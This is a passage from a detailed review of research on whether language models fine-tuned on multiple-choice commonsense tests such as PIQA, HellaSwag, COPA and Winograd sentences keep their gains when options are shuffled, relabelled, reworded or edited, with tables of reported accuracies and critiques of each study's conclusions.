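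Shi and colleagues conclude that BLOOM had memorised links between questions and letters. Many training examples for slot identification had the answer "b", and BLOOM kept answering "b" after the shuffle, when other letters were usually correct. They think the shuffle affected ChatGLM less because instruction tuning had prepared it to connect a letter with the option beside it.

### Why BLOOM fell to the level of guessing

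A model that ignored the options would score about 6.7% after shuffling. On 2,000 questions, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.6 points, so BLOOM's results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Training it on five times as much data raised its scores by only half a point.

The layout of the questions probably encouraged this. In Shi and colleagues' example prompts, the slots follow the order of the dataset's taxonomy, starting with "is" and "is a". If every training prompt used that order, "b" always meant "is a" in questions about objects and "event cause" in questions about events. The large number of "b" answers is further evidence of a fixed order, because if the 15 options were in random order, each letter would be correct only about 7% of the time.

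BLOOM may therefore have learned more than its shuffled score suggests. After the shuffle, a model that always answers "b" and a model that has memorised that "b" means "is a" would both answer "b" often. The second model would do so mostly when the correct relation is "is a", which would show some grasp of the relations. Scoring BLOOM's answers against the original option order would help tell the two apart, but Shi and colleagues report only the ordinary accuracy.

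The perturbed tests also covered only fine-tuned models, so gain retention can't be calculated. This matters less for BLOOM on slot identification, because its score on shuffled questions is still higher than the 3.9% it got on the original questions before fine-tuning. If the untuned model also scored 3.9% on shuffled questions, 3 to 4 points of the gain would survive, but a model could gain that much just by answering every question with a valid letter.

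Untuned BLOOM often gave answers in a form that strict matching could not recognise. In a manual check of 100 of its answers, strict matching recognised 2 correct ones, the study's more forgiving filter recognised 29, and people found 32. The filter solved most of the problem, but a score well below chance still suggests that many answers to slot questions were unusable.

The missing comparison is a bigger problem for ChatGLM, because its untuned version could already follow the format fairly well and may have been just as brittle.

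The contrast between BLOOM and ChatGLM also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models differ in their pretraining. BLOOMZ-7.1B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, would have made a better comparison. Shi and colleagues measured its zero-shot accuracy (75.8% on filling gaps and 16.5% on slots) but didn't fine-tune it.

The larger drops from relabelling may partly come from scoring, if the fine-tuned models kept writing letters where the program expected numbers.

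Naming slots is a doubtful test of common sense. Someone who knows that an army has a canteen could still hesitate between "has" and "spatially contains", because the right choice depends on how this taxonomy defines them. ChatGPT filled nearly 90% of the gaps correctly but was barely above chance on slots, so the two tasks evidently require different abilities. Even the dataset's quality inspectors reached an average Cohen's kappa of only 59.4%, where 0% means chance agreement and 100% means full agreement. BLOOM's collapse is good evidence that a model can learn letters in place of options, but much weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning improved its everyday knowledge.

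### Letter preferences in models without task training

Models can favour certain answer letters before anyone fine-tunes them on a test. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, call this selection bias and report that it was widespread among 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU questions whose correct answers were split equally among A, B, C and D, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

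They measured how accuracy changed when they moved every correct answer to the same letter, using each letter in turn. A model with no preference among the letters would score about the same each time. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, repeated the test on LLaMA2 models they had fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives MMLU accuracy from both studies, and its last column gives the average size of the four changes.

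| Model | Original | All A | All B | All C | All D | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, untuned | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 7.8 points |
| Falcon-instruct-40B, untuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 11.9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B, untuned | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, untuned | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 4.1 points |
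| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 7.7 points |
| LLaMA2-13B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% | 3.8 points |

The fine-tuned models' bias falls within the range of the untuned models' bias. The two groups contain different models, so the table can't show whether fine-tuning increased or reduced the bias.

A model's bias toward certain answer options may come from the letters themselves or from where the options stand in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated these by shuffling the labels, so that "B" could mark the third option, and by removing the labels altogether. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. They conclude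 that a preference for certain letters was a main cause of the bias, while the effect of position varied from model to model.

Replacing A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by only 1.4 points on MMLU and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Relabelling alone therefore doesn't necessarily do much harm to a model that hasn't trained on one set of labels. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was a much stronger model than BLOOM or ChatGLM, so it is only a rough control for the drops in CORECODE.

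### When fine-tuning makes answers more stable

The letter shortcut is much weaker when an option's letter does little to predict whether it is correct in the training data. Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2 on CommonsenseQA, where the five letters are correct about equally often in training. When they moved all the correct answers to the least favourable letter, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 77.2%, while the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 81.5% to 76.2%.

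These results matter more for everyday knowledge than BLOOM's slot scores, because CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge directly. Xue and colleagues don't give untuned scores for comparison, but unless the untuned model does better after the same move, a drop of 2.6 points can remove at most 2.6 points of the gain from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had added 20 points, for example, at least 87% of that gain would survive.

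The researchers suspected that the bias was larger on MMLU because the answer letters in its training data were unevenly distributed. To test this, they trained on fewer questions but showed each one with its options in every possible order, which kept the amount of training about the same. The bias fell considerably, so uneven training data seems to be a major cause. However, MMLU questions are also harder for these models, and a bias towards one letter is more likely to affect the answer when a model's confidence is low.

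Xue and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to weak symbol binding, meaning that the model doesn't reliably connect a letter with the text beside it. They measured this by presenting each question with its options in every possible order and calculating how often the model chose its most frequent answer text. Like the flip rate, this measures consistency rather than accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, which has 120 orders per question, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model chose that text in 93.1% of orders on average. On MMLU, which has 24 orders per question, the average was 78.9%.

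The best evidence on whether fine-tuning itself changes order sensitivity comes from testing the same model before and after. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B. The questions included sorting bank customers' messages and choosing a software tool, so they weren't commonsense tests. Shuffling the options once changed 20.0% of Qwen's answers and 11.9% of Gemma's before LoRA training on 9,100 questions, and 7.4% and 7.1% afterwards.

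Fine-tuning made both models more stable here, but the training program also randomly shuffled the options in each example, a deliberate remedy that many models are fine-tuned without. Shuffling may not be essential. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found that fine-tuning a small decision model reduced its flip rate from 25.8% to 11.4% without shuffling and to 7.2% with it, on training data that spread the correct answers evenly over the positions.

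The improvement may be partly because fine-tuned models are less often torn between options with similar scores. Khan and Logesh L found that the original model's answers flipped 54% of the time on the third of questions where it was least confident, but only 8% of the time where it was most confident. Any training that makes the right option score clearly higher than the others should therefore reduce the influence of order, even if the model is still slightly biased towards some positions.

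*Prism-1* also tested the effects of letters and positions separately, and its result differed from what Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. When the options stayed in place but exchanged letters, 14.0% of untuned Qwen's answers changed. When the options moved but kept their letters, 22.7% changed, more than under an ordinary shuffle. After fine-tuning, exchanging letters changed 3.8% of answers, but moving the options still changed 6.8% after three passes through the data.

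Newer models may depend more on position and less on letters. The two studies also measured different things, since Zheng and colleagues looked for an overall preference and Teng and colleagues counted changed answers. A list labelled C, A, D, B is also unusual. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo lost 3.3 points on MMLU with such labels, so some of the changed answers may come from the label order itself.

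### Balanced letters with unstable answers

A model can lose its preference for certain letters and still change its answers often. Hanna and Feng show this with four models that had no task training. Besides the flip rate, they used every rotation of the options to measure how much each model's accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this variation fell from 5.6 points to 0.8 when the model reasoned before answering, but the flip rate barely changed.

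Both results are possible because gains and losses at different positions can cancel out, so anyone who looked only at the balance would think that reasoning had fixed the problem.

This limits what a more even use of letters can show about fine-tuning. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2 chose C too often on American bar exam questions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on about 75 to 125 questions, its choices were close to balanced. Llama 3 also chose D less often. Fine-tuning therefore reduced a letter preference in both models, the opposite of what seems to have happened to BLOOM. But the models could still have changed their answers to the same question if its options were reordered.

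Greater stability does not always bring higher accuracy either. When Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions in its own words and then match its answer to an option, its flip rate fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, but its accuracy stayed at about 82%.

The flip rates also depended heavily on the test. GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 20.3% on MMLU to 6.1% on ARC-Challenge, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 22.5% to 8.4%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 31.2% to 14.2% and Llama's from 54.7% to 30.0%. All four models were more accurate on ARC-Challenge, which fits the idea that order matters most when a model is unsure. A fine-tuned model with higher accuracy should therefore flip less often even if training did not specifically reduce its sensitivity to order.

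Models that run on a company's servers can give a different answer when asked the same question twice, as Hanna and Feng acknowledge, so some flips are unrelated to the order of the options. Teng and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed 4.7% of the answers from Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model, while repeating the identical question changed 1.3%. This variation between runs explains a noticeable share of Jev's flips, but it is unlikely to explain a flip rate as high as Llama's.

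### Relabelling questions about machine faults

In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) used FailureSensorIQ, a set of 2,667 multiple-choice questions about which sensors can detect which faults in industrial machines. They trained small models on about 6,000 artificial questions with written reasoning from a larger model, and they randomised the positions of the answers. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 40.1% untuned to 51.1% after training.

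Lin and colleagues then perturbed the test in two ways. The first replaced the labels A to E with P to T. The second used a language model to paraphrase the questions and also moved the options in front of the question. The fine-tuned Llama lost an average of 19 points per perturbation, and a fine-tuned Ministral-8B lost 14. Paraphrasing lowered scores more than relabelling did. They take these drops as a sign that models often rely on memorised patterns and heuristics rather than deep understanding.

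The untuned Llama scored about 14% on the paraphrased questions, 26 points below its original score. The fine-tuned model's average loss of 19 points therefore doesn't show that the perturbations wiped out the 11-point gain from fine-tuning. Its advantage on the paraphrased questions shrank only if its score there fell by more than 26 points, which, given the average of 19, would mean that relabelling lowered its score by less than 12. If paraphrasing lowered its score by less than 26 points, its advantage over the untuned model grew.

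Lin and colleagues give no score for the untuned model on relabelled options, so the effect of relabelling on the gain from fine-tuning is unknown. Randomising the answer positions in training should have prevented the model from favouring one letter. But it couldn't teach the model to use the labels P to T, because those never appeared in the training questions.

Much of the original gain also came from how the models answered. Before fine-tuning, Llama named several options in 28% of its replies, which counted as wrong even when the correct option was among them. After fine-tuning, it did so in 17%. The share of Llama's replies that included the correct option, alone or with others, barely changed, from 60.0% to 62.1%. For Ministral, that share fell from 67.5% to 64.8%, although accuracy rose from 26.4% to 49.4%. Narrowing several options down to the correct one takes some knowledge, so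 the gain isn't only due to format, but the part due to format could easily survive new labels.

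## Deleting, rewording and editing questions after fine-tuning

Reordering and relabelling do not change the wording of a question. In other experiments on fine-tuned models, researchers delete the question, replace it with an unrelated one, reword it, or edit it so that a different option becomes correct. A model that matches answers to questions should do badly when the question is missing, keep its answer when only the wording changes, and change its answer when a different option becomes correct.

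### Answering without the question

Gopher could often pick the right option without seeing the question. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) tested whether fine-tuned models could do the same on PIQA, CommonsenseQA, the harder of the two ARC science sets and the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT). An ARCT item gives a reason and a claim, and the model must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one item, the reason is that people choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

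The researchers ran their full set of experiments on RoBERTa-large and on COMET(BART), a version of BART trained further on a database of everyday facts. Each has roughly 400 million parameters. Averaged over five training runs, RoBERTa scored 81.5% on ARCT, 78.9% on PIQA, 73.3% on CommonsenseQA and 41.1% on ARC.

They then cut part of the input from every question, retrained the models on what was left, and tested them on questions with the same part missing. The full-input scores below are slightly higher than the averages, apparently because they come from the best runs.

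| Test and missing part | Chance | RoBERTa, full | RoBERTa, partial | COMET(BART), full | COMET(BART), partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT, no reason | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| PIQA, no goal | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| ARC, no question | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, no question | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 72.7% | 18.4% |

On PIQA, RoBERTa beat chance by 29.5 points with the goal and by 23.5 points without it. On ARCT, it lost less than 5 points when the reason was removed. On CommonsenseQA, both models fell to about chance, as they should when part of the input is missing. This is probably in part because each correct answer in that test is also a wrong option for another question.

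Branco and colleagues take the ARCT and PIQA results as strong signs of shortcuts. They considered whether everyday knowledge could rule out one PIQA solution without the goal, but rejected this explanation because one solution in every pair would have to be blatantly nonsensical. But a model would score 73.5% if everyday knowledge ruled out one solution in only 47% of questions and it guessed on the rest. Everyday knowledge is enough for some PIQA items, such as the one about blowing into a tin can. In ARCT's Google item, a person could also pick the right assumption from the claim alone, because a world in which every search engine redirects to Google sounds like a monopoly.

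The researchers also checked whether the models could have memorised the questions in pretraining. They searched the models' known pretraining text for sequences of 8 to 13 words, depending on the test, from the test questions. They found overlaps for none of the ARCT questions, 1.2% of ARC, 5.1% of CommonsenseQA and 13.2% of PIQA. RoBERTa scored 83.5% on the overlapping PIQA questions and 78.9% on the others, so removing the overlaps would lower its PIQA score by only 0.6 points. The difference on ARC was larger (71.4% against 43.2%), but only 14 questions overlapped. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of these scores, although a search for exact sequences misses reworded copies.

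A search for simple cues also found little. Branco and colleagues looked for single words and word pairs that appear in only one option and tend to mark the right one. The most widespread word of this kind in PIQA was "a", which appeared in only one solution in 10% of questions, and that solution was right 52% of the time. They suspect that the models use more complex patterns but didn't identify any.

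### Cues and educated guesses

A model can also choose well from the options alone by inferring the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC and other tests and read the reasoning that some of them wrote. For the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question was about renewable resources and picked trees. When models guessed at an ARC question, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly.

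These were mostly large models without task training, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose. RoBERTa can't write out a guess. But the study shows that success without the question doesn't prove that a model relies on a superficial cue. Gopher, which also had no task training, got 73.2% from the PIQA solutions alone, nearly the same as RoBERTa, so a model can get this result on PIQA without fine-tuning.

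Fine-tuning seems to make a much bigger difference on HellaSwag. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the four endings without the description. It scored 87%, while Gopher, a model 70 times larger, had scored 57.0% from the endings alone. They repeated the experiment on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset that Chizhov and colleagues made after finding many faulty questions in HellaSwag. Without the description, untuned models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned Qwen3 scored 93%.

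Selecting better questions evidently didn't remove whatever separates right endings from wrong ones, which is most likely the machine-written style of the wrong endings. Chandak and colleagues found a similar effect in MMLU-Pro, which contains extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Given only the options, Qwen3-4B got 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 23% before and 10% by guessing.

However, Chandak and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use such cues when it can also see the question. Like Branco and colleagues, they trained models on incomplete questions, so the models could learn only from the cues. Both groups' results show what models can learn from a training set. To find out what an ordinary fine-tuned model has learned, researchers have to train it on complete questions and delete the question only at test time.

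### Questions that no longer have a right answer

In *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) fine-tuned a publicly available RoBERTa system separately on PIQA, HellaSwag, Social IQA and aNLI, a test in which the model reads two observations and picks the better of two explanations. They then altered the test questions so that no option was correct. In one version they deleted the question, and in another they replaced it with one from a different item.

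The model still picked the formerly correct option in 73% of PIQA items, 66% of HellaSwag items and 64% of aNLI items when the question was deleted. The next table shows how often it did so when the question was swapped.

| Test | Expected from guessing | Picked the formerly correct option |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 72% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61% |
| aNLI | 50% | 59% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 40% |

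Flip rates measure oversensitivity, which is when a model changes its answer even though the meaning of the question has stayed the same. Here the model often showed the opposite fault by keeping its answer after the question had been completely changed or deleted. Tests that only reword questions can't detect this fault and even reward it.

Shen and Kejriwal believe that an ideal model would choose at random among options that are all incorrect. That standard is debatable, because a person who had to choose between blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag, without being told the goal, would probably still pick the bag. But the person would notice that the goal was missing, and the model's confidence suggests that it mostly did not detect this. Shen and Kejriwal tried to separate original questions from altered ones by the probability the model gave its top choice. On PIQA this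 worked 53% of the time for deleted questions and 55% for swapped ones, barely better than chance. It worked best on Social IQA, at 70% for deleted questions.

A third version kept the question but replaced the correct option with the correct answer to another question. RoBERTa then usually chose one of the original wrong options, picking the replacement in only 13% of aNLI items and 37% of PIQA items. Shen, in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, describes this as choosing whatever is superficially closest to the question. This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because the replacement often concerns different people or objects, and a wrong explanation about the right person may still be the best option left.

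The study can't show how much of this behaviour came from fine-tuning. Its untuned RoBERTa scored at chance on both the original and the altered questions, probably because its classification head was untrained, and a model that guesses won't appear to prefer the old answer. Gopher's score when given only the solutions suggests that pretraining can produce much of the preference on PIQA, while fine-tuning probably adds to it on HellaSwag.

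### TextFooler

Branco and colleagues also tested for oversensitivity with TextFooler, a program that estimates which words matter most to the model's answer and replaces them one by one with words of similar meaning, until the answer changes or it runs out of acceptable replacements. One ARC question asks what will suffer if a student puts off writing down the results of an experiment. RoBERTa correctly chose "the ability to write a valid report", but switched to an option about following directions after TextFooler changed "ability" to "capacity" in that option.

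To preserve meaning, each new word and each altered sentence had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, where 1 is identical. The sentence threshold was more lenient than the 0.98 recommended by an earlier study, which had compared programs that replace words in this way with human judgements. The study also found that these programs can introduce many grammatical errors.

| Test | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after | COMET(BART), before | COMET(BART), after |
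|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 83.1% | 47.6% | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| PIQA | 79.5% | 30.6% | 79.4% | 28.6% |
| ARC | 43.5% | 15.7% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.8% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 50.1% |

Accuracy can fall below chance here because TextFooler attacks the questions a model gets right and keeps trying changes until one makes the model answer wrongly. The final score therefore measures the worst case and isn't comparable with the accuracy drop from an ordinary rewording, which someone writes without checking the model's answers.

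Branco and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA, the test that had held up best when they deleted the question, also lost the least under attack. They see this as further evidence that shortcuts affect the other three tests. The results fit that explanation, but there are simpler ones. CommonsenseQA options are often a single word, while Shen and Kejriwal found that the PIQA solutions their model selected averaged about 19 words. Longer options give TextFooler more words to try replacing. Many pairs of PIQA solutions also differ by only a word or two, so even a close synonym could change which solution is better. Without human scores on the altered questions, we can't tell how often that happened. Branco and colleagues also didn't attack untuned models, so we don't know how much of the gain from fine-tuning survives the attack.

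On PIQA, fine-tuned RoBERTa usually kept its answer when the goal was deleted, but TextFooler could often change the answer by substituting a few synonyms. These models may rely mainly on the wording of the solutions, which TextFooler can alter but deleting the goal does not. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the two results come from separately trained models.

### Reworded Winograd sentences

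The best comparison of untuned models, fine-tuned models and people on reworded questions is *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020). They started with 285 Winograd sentences, such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," and changed each one in up to seven ways that should not affect the answer. They changed the tense, made the people plural, swapped men's names for women's, made the sentence passive, inserted a relative clause after the first name, added an adverb, or replaced names and nouns with others of the same kind.

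The study tested BERT and RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the full WinoGrande set of about 40,000 sentences, and BERT on 2.4 million automatically made examples and 1,322 Winograd-like sentences. Three people answered each item, and the majority answer was used for the human scores. Stability is the percentage of reworded sentences on which the answer stayed the same, so for a single change it equals 100% minus the flip rate.

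| | Original accuracy | Average accuracy after rewording | Average drop | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untuned | 61.8% | 60.4% | 1.3 points | 81.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.3% | 70.0% | 2.8 points | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa, untuned | 69.8% | 64.3% | 5.2 points | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 1.1 points | 95.2% |
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 3.8 points | 94.3% |

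The drops compare each reworded set with the same sentences in their original form, because not every change could be made to every sentence. In this comparison, fine-tuning improved RoBERTa by about 19 points on the original sentences and about 23 on the reworded ones, a gain retention of roughly 121%. BERT lost little of its gain, which fell from about 11 points to just under 10, or 86% retention.

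Fine-tuning helped RoBERTa most where it had been weakest. When Abdou and colleagues swapped the gender of the names, RoBERTa without fine-tuning scored 53.6%, close to guessing, and gave the same answer as before the swap 61.3% of the time. The fine-tuned version scored 86.5% and gave the same answer 97.4% of the time. The fine-tuned model scored lowest, 83.6%, on sentences with a changed voice, possibly because nearly all of them had become passive and only about 5% of WinoGrande sentences are passive.

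Fine-tuned RoBERTa lost less accuracy than people did and was about as stable, although people remained more accurate on every type of change. Some human errors may be due to poor sentences rather than lapses. Three linguistics students examined the 99 reworded items that the majority had got wrong and judged 10 too ambiguous to solve. They solved 67 of the other 89, so most of the items still had a clear answer.

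The comparison is somewhat unfair to untuned RoBERTa because the researchers scored the two versions differently. They scored the untuned version by hiding the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of the two candidate nouns, and the fine-tuned version by feeding in the whole sentence with each candidate in place. New names can be rarer or split into more tokens, which affects the first method more directly. The researchers used the first method for both versions of BERT, and fine-tuning raised its stability by only about 4 points overall. Stability rose by 17.5 points when they changed names and nouns, but fell slightly when they inserted a relative clause.

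The size of the training set also mattered. With 160 or 640 WinoGrande examples, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed close to chance. With 2,558, it did much better than the untuned model on reworded sentences, and larger sets added less and less. Abdou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make models more robust, but they leave open whether this counts as better reasoning, since people handle the changes without practising on thousands of similar sentences. A model that gives stable answers may still rely on word associations, which usually survive rewording.

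Most of the evidence on reworded commonsense questions after ordinary fine-tuning comes from models of RoBERTa's age and size. Newer studies tend to test something different. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers PIQA and HellaSwag but mainly tests general instruction-tuned models. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with LoRA and tested them on reworded questions, some from CommonsenseQA, but the training taught the models to compare paraphrases. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that lost accuracy on paraphrased questions about machine faults had not been trained on a commonsense test. It is an open question whether ordinary fine-tuning would stabilise a current model as much as it did RoBERTa, particularly as the current model may be more stable to begin with.

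### Edits that change the answer

Edits that reverse the answer can expose such shortcuts. *COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of about 4,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence is true and the other is false, and they differ by only a few words. For example, it is true that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up spilled milk, but false if the spill is cereal. The model judges each sentence separately.

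| Model, fine-tuned | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4% | 33.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% |

UnifiedQA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had already trained on many other question-answering datasets, did best but got both sentences right in only about half the pairs. It got 71.3% of single sentences right, so if its mistakes were scattered at random, it would solve 0.713 × 0.713, or 51%, of the pairs. Its low pair score therefore mostly reflects its overall error rate rather than a specific failure to notice the edits.

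The low scores are also partly due to how Singh and colleagues collected the sentences. They paid workers extra for each sentence that fooled a RoBERTa model and discarded pairs in which neither sentence did. People still found the sentences easy, so they are not unreasonable, but the scores are weak evidence of how fine-tuned models would handle edits to ordinary questions. The models also had only 804 training pairs.

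Another experiment by Singh and colleagues gives clearer evidence that models can miss an edit. They trained DeBERTa-large on 800 sentences from 800 different pairs, so it never saw both versions of a sentence. It judged 56.5% of test sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 19.0% of pairs, which is below chance and well below the 32% expected if its mistakes were independent. These scores imply that it gave both sentences the same verdict in 75% of pairs. When the model was instead trained on 400 complete pairs, also 800 sentences, it got 40.5% of test pairs right and repeated its verdict in 46%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first model had memorised which surface patterns went with which label. Ordinary training sets mostly resemble the first one, because they rarely contain two nearly identical questions with different answers.

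Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, found a similar weakness in models fine-tuned on COPA. In this test, the model reads an event and chooses which of two sentences describes its cause or, in other questions, its effect. For "The accident was my fault", the effect is "I felt guilty", and the original wrong option is "I pressed charges". Han and Wang replaced that option with a plausible cause, "I was absent-minded". They then asked for the effect in one version of the question and the cause in another, so the correct option changed while the two options stayed the same.

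DeBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original questions to 72.3% on the new ones, and RoBERTa-large's from 86.3% to 73.0%. BERT's fell from 69.5% to 51.5%, which is close to chance. People got 98% of the original questions right and 99% to 100% of the new ones, so the new questions were not harder for them.

Han and Wang attribute the drops to models choosing the sentence most similar in meaning to the event. To test this, they added the event itself as a third option. This option is always wrong, since an event can't be its own cause or effect, but it is the closest match in meaning. BERT's accuracy was 59.3% when the third option was a random sentence and 11.6% when it was the event. DeBERTa's accuracy fell less, from 90.8% to 77.9%.

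They also ran the original test with the question type chosen at random, so about half the questions asked for a cause instead of an effect, or the reverse. If DeBERTa had relied on the question type, it would have had to guess on that half and would have scored about 71%. It scored 87.8%, which implies that it kept the original answer on about 84% of the questions with the wrong type. Shen and Kejriwal's model likewise often kept its answer when they swapped the question.

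The models' input did not include the word "cause" or "effect". It showed the question type only by placing the supposed cause before the supposed effect, and a model could answer most original COPA questions without using that order. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gave the models little training in telling causes from effects. Han and Wang then added a term to the training loss that penalised a model for preferring either option when the order was reversed. DeBERTa's accuracy rose to 86.3% on the new questions and improved slightly on the original ones, which showed that it could learn the distinction.

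## How models without task training handle altered questions

Models without task training lose accuracy on altered questions, sometimes 20 points or more. Fine-tuning seemed the obvious cause of such losses because most of the experiments with deleted, reworded and edited questions tested models that researchers had fine-tuned on similar questions, but some of the brittleness may predate fine-tuning.

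The main recent studies of untuned models didn't fine-tune the same models for comparison, so they can't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning survives when questions are altered. Some of the models may also have been trained on the tests' public training sets.

### Seven versions of a HellaSwag question

For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, half from HellaSwag and half from a Chinese dataset of the same design. Qwen-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, drafted 24,260 variants, and human checkers kept 11,200. The researchers then tested 41 models. The scores below are averages over English and Chinese.

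| | Original questions | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 17.2 points |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 20.2 points |
| Llama3-70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.1% | 41.7% | 13.4 points |

The variants were no harder for people, so Li and colleagues infer that the models do not truly understand the commonsense knowledge involved. The commercial models wrote out their answers, while for open models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama3, a program picked the option with the highest likelihood, adjusted for length. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

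The variants also differ greatly in difficulty. In one English question, a woman bends down and grips a barbell, and in the correct ending she lifts it over her head. The next table shows how each variant changes this question and how two Qwen2.5 models scored on all the English questions of that type. The last column shows the larger model's results when it was given three solved examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

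| Variant | The barbell question | 0.5B | 72B | 72B, examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What happens next? | 49.5% | 72.0% | – |
| Restatement | The scene and the right ending in other words | 67% | 86% | 92% |
| Causal inference | Why does she lift the bar? | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| Sentence ordering | Put the sentences in order | 37% | 71% | 81% |
| Critical testing | She postpones her workout, and a fifth option is that none of the others fits | 34% | 43% | 59% |
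| Scenario refinement | She decides not to lift the bar, so what does she do instead? | 35% | 34% | 58% |
| Reverse conversion | What happened before the lift? | 36% | 30% | 67% |
| Negation | What will she not do? | 7% | 5% | 80% |

Restating the correct endings while leaving the wrong ones unchanged was meant to make the questions harder, but it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the English questions by 14 points. This is probably because Qwen-Max's restatements were in fluent modern prose, while the wrong endings kept the clumsy wording of an older language model, and likelihood scoring favours fluent text. On the Chinese questions, where a recent model had written all the original options, restatement lowered the same model's accuracy only from 71% to 69%.

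### Negated and unanswerable questions

Negation was by far the hardest variant. The models averaged 9.0%, below the 25% that random guessing would get. Three of the four options are things the woman might well do next, and the right answer is the absurd one, so a model that ignored the word "not" would score close to zero.

A model could also fail these questions because it predicts text well. People rarely write that someone will not do something absurd, since nobody would have expected it. After "the lady will not", ordinary text is more likely to continue with lifting the barbell than with the intended answer, "swings and lands in her arms". Likelihood scoring selects the most natural continuation, even though the right answer to these questions is an unlikely one.

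The right answer in the English example is also ungrammatical, because it begins with "swings", which can't follow "will not". Two of the wrong options begin with "bend" and "adjust", which fit grammatically. Grammar isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B scored only 8% on the Chinese negations, and Chinese verbs don't change form.

With three examples and written reasoning, the same model got 80% of the English negations right, and the 7-billion-parameter version went from 5% to 78%. The models evidently had most of the knowledge these questions require, but likelihood scoring didn't elicit it, so the low scores are poor evidence that the models lack common sense.

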